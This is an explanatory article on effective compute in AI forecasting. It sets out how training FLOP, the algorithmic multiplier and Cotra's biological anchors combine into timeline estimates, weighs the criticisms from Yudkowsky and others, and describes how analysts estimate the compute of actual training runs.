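# Objections to effective compute as the main variable of AI forecasts

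## How a forecast is built on effective compute

Forecasters use effective compute to express progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a single number. It is the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the methods. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute some future kind of AI would need, projects how fast the available amount will grow, and predicts the year in which there will be enough. Such forecasts have shaped much of the debate since 2020 about when AI might match human workers, and AI companies have written effective compute into their safety policies. Critics argue that one number cannot capture what data, ideas, people and institutions contribute. Many also reject the comparison with the human brain that some forecasters use to estimate the amount needed.

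### Training compute and loss

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and the rate at which a machine performs it is measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Two years later, Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

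Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it can predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of general text. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model for use. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

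Loss is the model's prediction error on text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Forecasters care about loss because it falls in a regular way as training compute C rises, provided that the developer enlarges the model and its data in suitable proportion. A common form for the relation is

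L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L₀ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to completed training runs. With b at 0.05, say, ten times more compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next factor of ten cuts what remains by 11 per cent again. This is why forecasters think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

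Loss is only a proxy for ability. In a short post against using effective compute, Thomas Larsen points out that some techniques improve performance on practical tasks without improving text prediction. One example is letting a model reason in writing before it answers. Forecasters therefore often use a benchmark score, or an index that combines many benchmarks, instead of loss.

### The compute multiplier

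Suppose that a researcher plots capability against training compute for one method, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The result is a rising curve. Someone then finds a better method, and a second curve appears to the left of the old one, because each level of capability now takes less compute. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture to define the quantity. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier m, meaning how many times more training compute the older method would need to match the newer one. If f is the capability curve of the old method, the new method reaches f(m × C) with compute C, and

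effective compute = m × C

A training run of 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 3 counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, because it produces a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP under the old method.

The multiplier is relative to a baseline method, much as a sum in constant prices is relative to a base year. If one method is three times as efficient as the baseline and a later method is three times as efficient again, 10^25 FLOP spent on the later method counts as 9 × 10^25 against the original baseline and 3 × 10^25 against the intermediate method. Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. If a task that took 10^24 FLOP takes a quarter of that a year later, the multiplier has grown fourfold, whatever the cause. The cause may well be cleaner training data rather than a new algorithm, which is why Epoch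 AI prefers the term "software progress".

A single multiplier fully describes the shift only if the two curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain is larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^20, and a forecaster has to say where on the curve the measurement applies. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually larger model, causes a different problem. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. But as Epoch AI notes, if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation gives a developer with 10^25 FLOP no access to capabilities beyond the existing frontier. The curve has moved left at the bottom and stayed where it was at the top, so an increase in effective compute can't be read in the usual way, as equivalent to having more compute for reaching new capabilities.

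### From a requirement to a date

A forecaster first chooses a requirement, the amount of effective compute assumed to be enough for a given level of AI. The best-known example is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra stated the requirement as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020, the baseline year. She derived it from biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation done by a brain, during a lifetime of learning, or by evolution.

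Next comes a projection of physical compute, which is a product of three terms:

training FLOP = spending on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × length of the training run in seconds

A billion dollars of hardware that delivers 10^10 FLOP/s for each dollar performs 10^19 FLOP/s. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that makes about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (A forecaster who starts from the rental cost of the run has already paid for the time, and would count it twice by multiplying by the length of the run.)

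The forecaster then projects the multiplier, usually by extending a past rate of algorithmic progress, and looks for the date at which available effective compute reaches the requirement. If physical compute grows by a factor g each year, the multiplier by a factor h, and today's largest run has effective compute E, then a requirement R comes within reach after

t = log(R / E) / log(g × h) years

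If physical compute and the multiplier each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches a requirement one million times larger than today's largest run in 6.3 years. If methods don't improve and only physical compute triples, it takes 12.6 years. At ninefold growth, raising the requirement tenfold adds about one year, however distant the target already was. An error in the growth rate, by contrast, lengthens or shortens the whole wait, so it affects forecasts of distant events the most.

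Published forecasts are less tidy than this. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report from 2022, sets out the trends that Cotra assumed:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a fall of six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest country.
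- The efficiency of methods doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

Until any ceiling is reached, these trends together multiply affordable effective compute by about 2.5 each year. Each additional order of magnitude in the requirement then adds roughly two and a half years to the forecast, more than twice as long as in the ninefold example.

Cotra also replaced the single requirement with a probability distribution. The probability that the necessary compute is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below the effective compute available in that year. The results were about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The figure for 2100 is well below 100 per cent partly because Cotra reserved a tenth of the probability for the case in which every anchor is much too low.

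These are probabilities that a developer could afford a certain training run, not that transformative AI will exist. Cotra thought the calculation overstates the chances of transformative AI in the near term, since regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay it. For distant dates, she expected the calculation to understate the chances, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

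### Forecasts and policies that use the quantity

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's structure and added a feedback loop, in which effective compute grows faster once AI systems do part of the research that improves AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The same essay attributes most of what now appears to be Cotra's error to underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress.

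The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a model in December 2025 that estimates when AI could take over the coding work of an AI company. Its target is based on time horizons rather than on the brain. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Effective compute is still the measure of progress towards that target. In the model, effective compute grew 10,000-fold from OpenAI's GPT-4 to its GPT-5. Growth of ninefold a year would have produced only about a 200-fold increase in the 29 months between the two releases. Two forecasters can therefore use "effective compute" for quantities that differ by a factor of fifty, so a reader comparing their numbers needs to know the baseline and the measure of capability behind each.

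AI companies adopted effective compute for a different purpose, to decide when a model has changed enough to need new safety tests. Larsen quotes an OpenAI commitment to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. He also quotes Anthropic's definition of effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic proposed to track this through measures such as loss on a test set. In Larsen's reading, OpenAI did not define the term, and Anthropic did not specify which techniques formed the baseline or at what scale the comparison applied.

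More recent versions of these policies use the idea in other ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses effective compute to illustrate a pace of progress. One of its thresholds for dangerous capability is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from the automation of research. A footnote explains what doubling means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring something like 81-fold, because two ordinary years of progress have to fit into one.

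OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sets a similar threshold without using effective compute. One of its signs of critical self-improvement is an advance of one model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. It also notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which complicates any policy that schedules tests by training compute alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, states that it depends on specific legal compute thresholds and that the Preparedness Framework does not. This may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness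 Framework.

### The objection, the defence and where they meet

The general objection is that effective compute groups under one name several processes that may not advance together. Nobody can schedule new ideas the way a factory schedules chip production, and a gain from better data may not repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's method partly on these grounds. He expected a change of paradigm that would not count as algorithmic progress, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. Larsen objects to how effective compute is measured. The multiplier is whatever number makes the new method's results match the old method's curve, so it changes with the test, the scale and the baseline. He would prefer companies to define their triggers directly in benchmark scores. Larsen credits the argument mainly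 to conversations with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, so the dispute is not simply between people who build such models and people who reject them.

Forecasters answer that compute is the input they can count, because it has a unit and a record of prices and spending, while "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit. *Grokking Bioanchors* argues that many methods now in use were decades old and became competitive only when researchers gained access to more compute. Astral Codex Ten judges that progress since 2020 has been measurable as a multiple of compute. Because the forecast is built from separate parts, a sceptic can also replace one part and keep the rest. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* presents figures for some of Cotra's inputs from participants in a forecasting tournament. Holden Karnofsky offers a more modest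 defence in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the plausible dates, and he does not expect it to name one.

The specific objections apply to different steps of the calculation. Those about the brain concern the estimate of how much compute is required. Critics question whether a biological quantity has any bearing on what a machine needs, and how a forecaster can use anchors whose central estimates run from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. Other objections concern the projection of physical compute, where it is hard to decide what to count. Developers rarely publish figures for post-training, and the usual count for a distilled model omits the compute used to train its larger teacher.

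Most of the dispute is about the multiplier. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of its yearly growth range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Critics add that it varies with scale, test and baseline, that a breakthrough may not fit a smooth trend, and that the figure does not show how much of the gain came from data. They also question projecting it by calendar year, because better methods depend on the work of people and organisations. To get a date from the point where the two lines cross, the forecaster has to narrow a range of requirements that spans many orders of magnitude, and assume that enough effective compute is sufficient for the capability. Someone who doubts that assumption can extend the trend in measured capabilities directly, without using compute.

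## Setting the requirement from the brain

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure how much compute it takes. Many forecasters instead start from the human brain, which can already do the work such a model would take over. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then convert that rate into an amount of training compute. Each step can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

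### The brain's rate of computation

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential early estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it better than the rest of the brain. He assumed that the retina's function is to detect edges and motion, estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 calculations per second to do the same, and scaled this up to a whole brain. Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) shows that the scaling factor can be anything from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use or number of cells, which puts the brain at between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second. Carlsmith lists Moravec's own total as 10^14, while Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives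 it as 10^13. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling that an expected stimulus is absent.

Carlsmith's article summarises a much longer investigation, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he carried out at Open Philanthropy with advice from more than 30 experts. He considered four methods and gave most weight to counting the events by which brain cells signal to each other. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and the junctions between them, called synapses, number between 10^14 and 10^15. On Carlsmith's reading of the evidence, an average neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives

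(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

In the simplest model, a spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by a fixed amount. A computer can represent this with one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per event in case the process is more complicated, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gave the same range. He thought learning would plausibly fit within that range too, and that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, many of them slower or less precise, would not add much.

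The result depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. Many earlier estimates used about 100 spikes per second, which would raise the number of synaptic events at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith gave most weight to evidence from the brain's energy supply. He cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

His second method, which follows Moravec, takes a part of the brain whose function software can approximate and scales up to the whole brain. One image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, so it would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match a person, who can recognise about ten images a second. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neurons alone would put the whole brain at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than classify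 pictures, and nobody knows how large a correction that requires. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the output of the retina gives a much higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Landauer's principle in physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second, and may erase far fewer. For the last method, AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how fast signals travel between neurons and assumed that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers do, which gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported this estimate without vetting it.

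He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both estimates are conditional on having the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

Neuroscience offers few ways to check such figures. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. He also describes an experiment in which two researchers applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything. They found structure in the data but did not learn how the chip processes information. Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative.

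### From a lifetime to six anchors

Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain, and asked how much a brain computes while a person grows up. She allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Replacing 10^15 with the low or high end of Carlsmith's range changes the answer to 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, which is ten times the lower figure and a thousandth of the higher one.

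Cotra centred her lifetime anchor a thousand times above 10^24 FLOP, a shift she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason for it was that machine-learning systems need far more experience than people do, and babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects or language that a model would have to acquire. She also drew on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy use but three to five orders worse in manufacturing cost, and she thought training resembled manufacture.

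Cotra next adjusted the estimate to account for existing systems. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP. She ruled out any requirement below that level and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, because if a somewhat larger training run could have produced a transformative model, a company would probably have paid for it. This moved the median of the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

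She placed most weight on three neural-network anchors, which use the brain to set the size of the model and take the amount of training from machine learning. The calculation is

training FLOP = F × H × N, where N = K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in a second. Cotra set F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient. P is the number of parameters. She estimated it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. N is the number of training examples, which grows with P according to two constants fitted to past results, K and α, where α is about 0.8.

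The remaining term is H, the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. For predicting text, it may be a single word. For learning to master a new profession, it could be months or years, because it takes that long to find out how well the learning went. Cotra considered a short horizon with a median of 32 seconds, a medium one of about nine hours and a long one of about a year. The resulting requirements are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, these imply roughly a million human lifetimes of experience for the short horizon, three billion for the medium and ten trillion for the long.

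This calculation magnifies errors in the brain estimate. If F is ten times larger, P is also ten times larger and N is 10^0.8 times larger, so the requirement is about 63 times larger. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain becomes a range of about seven for training, as wide as the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized rate of computation and a horizon of years, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, so a developer might also search a small space. The anchor gives a training requirement of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical, and applied the idea to mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome determined the number of parameters, training a model with a tenth of a mouse's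 brainpower to learn new video games as quickly as people do would have cost only about 2.25 million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried to train such models without success.

For the evolution anchor she added up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago. She took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm, which performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed a population of 10^21:

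10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

Astral Codex Ten gives this anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's inputs support 10^41. A lower rate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which she uses elsewhere in the same document, also supports 10^41.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
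| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s and the size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems in history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | – | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

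The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she expected other people's to differ. Secondary accounts don't always copy them correctly. Teaching material from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, swaps the figures for the short and long horizons, which lowers the combined probability of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors from a quarter to a fifth.

### Whether the comparison holds

One objection is that a synaptic event is not a floating-point operation, so a brain has no FLOP/s to measure. Carlsmith largely agrees. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no clear answer, but an engineer can still work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that carries the same traffic. Likewise, his figures estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance, and they don't assume that the brain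 does anything resembling arithmetic. This answers the objection, but the number that is enough may be far more than the minimum. The figures also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves, either of which can limit a computer that has FLOP/s to spare.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that the minimum computation needed for intelligence is well below what the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in an instant can take no more than about 100 sequential steps, with a vast number of neurons working in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps in a second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is often impossible, so some tasks that take neurons many operations should take chips few. He also argues that the brain uses about half a million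 times the thermodynamic minimum energy, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns the energy used per operation, not the number of operations intelligence needs.

The compute a brain uses to run doesn't determine how much is needed to train a machine. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec expected human-level AI once supercomputers could match the brain's rate, which he projected for about 2010. Supercomputers reached that rate, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's neural-network anchors avoid this mistake by estimating training compute separately, but most of that estimate comes from outside biology. F and, less directly, P are based on the brain, while the amount of experience is based on a trend fitted to much smaller models and a guess about the horizon.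 Someone who accepts everything Carlsmith wrote about the brain can still place the training requirement at 10^31 or 10^38 FLOP.

One reason to think the evolution anchor is too high is that natural selection is a less efficient search than gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the error, whereas natural selection acts only on whether an animal leaves offspring, which is partly luck. Cotra gives further reasons. Ecology set the size of animal populations, with no pressure to save computation. AlphaStar learned to play a complicated strategy game with only as much computation as evolution used in a small fraction of a second, at her estimated rate. She left the figure at 10^41 FLOP partly because she might have missed computation that would raise it. For example, the sum covers only nervous systems.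 Animals also evolved in a physical world, which a developer repeating the process would have to simulate or replace, so 10^41 FLOP is a safe ceiling only if providing that environment takes little computation.

The difference in data is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts to about 100 lifetimes of reading. By her count, AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of play. People may learn from so much less because evolution equipped them in advance, in which case a count of one lifetime leaves out most of the training. Or the brain may use a better learning method, which researchers could discover. The first explanation supports a requirement far above 10^24 FLOP. The second supports a high requirement only while the better method remains unknown, and the estimates of the brain don't indicate how long that will be.

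### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks corrections of this kind cannot fix the method. His essay is a dialogue with forecasters from 1988 to 2020, many of whose lines he invented. Each forecaster notices that the previous one chose the wrong biological quantity and proposes another. His central example is energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

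He divides the date of AGI into three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is necessary at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs only for the first. A biological anchor describes what evolution needed with its own methods, which is different from the third unknown. He also thinks that, because knowledge accumulates, one can tell in advance which way such estimates will be wrong. He says that around 2006, years before he knew gradient descent would become the standard method, he dismissed a figure of about 10^43 operations for evolution as too high, because it assumed that people would build a mind without learning anything about how to design one.

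Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputes the 20-watt example. He would take a power-based analysis seriously if AI performance had improved steadily with the power used, if machines had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This is a fair answer to the objection that the choice of unit is arbitrary. It gives less support to the claim that a machine's total should be close to the brain's, because performance can rise steadily with compute and still reach the human level at a thousand times the brain's figure or at a thousandth of it.

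His main reply is that the anchors set upper bounds on the compute required. If a developer could afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, then somebody would probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument that better methods will appear supports the bound, because it implies that the true requirement is lower. Cotra reasoned similarly when she gave a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020, provided that the necessary data and environments were available.

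Yudkowsky anticipated this reply too. An upper bound holds only if the brute-force method works, and he thought it probably would not. He expected that scaling up the GPT architecture would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten observes that the scaling trends have mostly held since then, which favours Karnofsky, although developers have also added training methods that GPT-3 lacked. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about how forecasters should use the estimate. Karnofsky wants to persuade people who assume that transformative AI is far off, and even a loose upper bound is informative to them. He grants that people who already expect it soon for other reasons need not change their minds because of the anchors.

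### The anchors and the training runs since 2020

Google's PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime figure in 2022, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest published estimates for a training run were about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, or 500 times the computation of a human lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s. Neither model caused anything like a second Industrial Revolution. If the brain estimate is roughly right, a forecaster who held that 10^24 FLOP would be enough with the methods of the day was therefore wrong. If the brain's true figure is 10^17 FLOP/s, Grok 4 used only five times the computation of a lifetime, which is a much weaker test.

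Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor is harder to judge because its median requirement, 10^28 FLOP, assumes the methods of 2020. Grok 4 benefited from about five more years of algorithmic progress, so the comparison depends on the compute multiplier. At the rate Cotra assumed for this anchor, a doubling every three and a half years, Grok 4's effective compute is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is short of the median. Astral Codex Ten cites a more recent estimate of threefold a year, or a factor of 243 over five years. That puts Grok 4 at about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, twelve times the median. With the higher multiplier, the absence of transformative AI counts against the lifetime anchor but doesn't refute it, because Cotra gave the distribution a long tail above the median.

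The other anchors remain untested. Even with the higher multiplier, the short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP is about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute. These training runs also do not bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a mind could run on less computation than a brain, because that claim is about what is possible with knowledge that nobody has yet.

Astral Codex Ten goes further and says the anchor with a horizon of seconds has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and are making progress on those that take hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change during training improved the model, whereas the time horizons in recent evaluations measure the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete. A model can learn largely by predicting the next token and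 still complete a task that takes hours. Cotra wrote in 2020 that skills learned over short spans might transfer to longer ones. If they do, progress on hour-long tasks is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

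## Counting physical compute and what the count leaves out

The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is an estimate, as are most totals for recent models from companies that keep their methods private. Forecasters still regard physical compute as the best-measured part of effective compute, and the arithmetic behind the estimates is simple. But the estimates are uncertain because developers don't disclose some details, and the totals leave out some computation that improves a model.

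### Two ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives two main methods for cases where a developer has published no total. One is to count the operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, this gives

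training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where D includes repeats if the developer goes through the data more than once.

A comment on *how to update if pre training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, supplies the inputs for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

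6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula uses only the active parameters because the model is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a total 18 times too high.

The formula is an approximation. For Google's original 2017 transformer, whose basic design nearly all language models now use, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 with the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. Its figure is higher mostly because it counts about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words to numbers, and using those tables takes almost no arithmetic.

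The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak rate that chips achieve, since they spend some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. OpenAI wrote that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. The V100's peak rate is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, or 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP at 50 per cent. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because it then doesn't have to guess the utilisation.

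It also gives each estimate one of three labels, meant as 90 per cent confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate in which only the utilisation is unknown counts as Confident. The GPT-4 estimate, which relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, is Speculative.

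These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the forecast. Cotra's anchors, for example, span thirteen orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a threefold error moves the forecast date by half a year and a 31-fold error moves it by about a year and a half. At the 2.5-fold annual growth Cotra assumed, the same errors move it by a little over one year and almost four years.

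### Comparing and projecting compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticises laws that single out models above a fixed number of FLOP but grants that the unit has advantages. A training run takes the same number of operations on any hardware, so two laboratories with different chips can compare totals. A few cloud companies host most of this training and could infer the number. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI adds that developers roughly allocate compute before training begins and others can audit it afterwards.

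A forecaster can also break growth in compute into parts and check each one. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's figures for frontier models since 2018: each year the number of chips grew 1.7-fold, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of the chips 1.4-fold. Together these multiply to about 3.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between this combined trend and the one it measured directly from recorded totals. It could say little about utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models.

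Splitting compute growth into its parts shows where a projection may fail. If training runs start at 100 days and grow 50% longer each year, they will last a full year after a little more than three years. Developers are unlikely to lengthen runs much beyond that while better chips keep arriving, and without longer runs, compute growth falls to about 2.4-fold a year.

Another check is to compare growth in training compute with growth in chip supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Heffernan cites fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier language models. If both trends continued and runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of the world's chips would about double every year, which can't go on for long.

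Compute can also be counted in electricity. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) considers a future run on 400,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most developers use for training. These would fill about 5,556 racks at 140 kilowatts each, or 0.78 gigawatts in total. Infobae adds 50 per cent for cooling and other systems, which makes about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI adds only 8 per cent for data centres in 2025, which would make the total 0.84 gigawatts. Either estimate is precise enough to compare with the power stations and grid connections that companies have announced, whereas nobody can do a similar calculation for ideas.

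### What developers disclose

Outsiders know few of the inputs to either formula for the leading models of 2026. Infobae reports that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 100,000 GPUs for between 90 and 120 days. If these were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and utilisation was 30 to 50 per cent, the run took between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the peak rate doubles and so does the estimate. If it used the previous generation of chips, at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the estimate falls to between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

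So even if the chip count and run length are both right, the compute estimate still spans more than a factor of ten. Infobae also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but this is not an independent check because it comes from multiplying the same chips and days by an hourly rental price.

Laboratories have commercial reasons for this secrecy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pre-training metrics as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026 when it published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of company code, but loss figures don't show how much compute was used to train the models.

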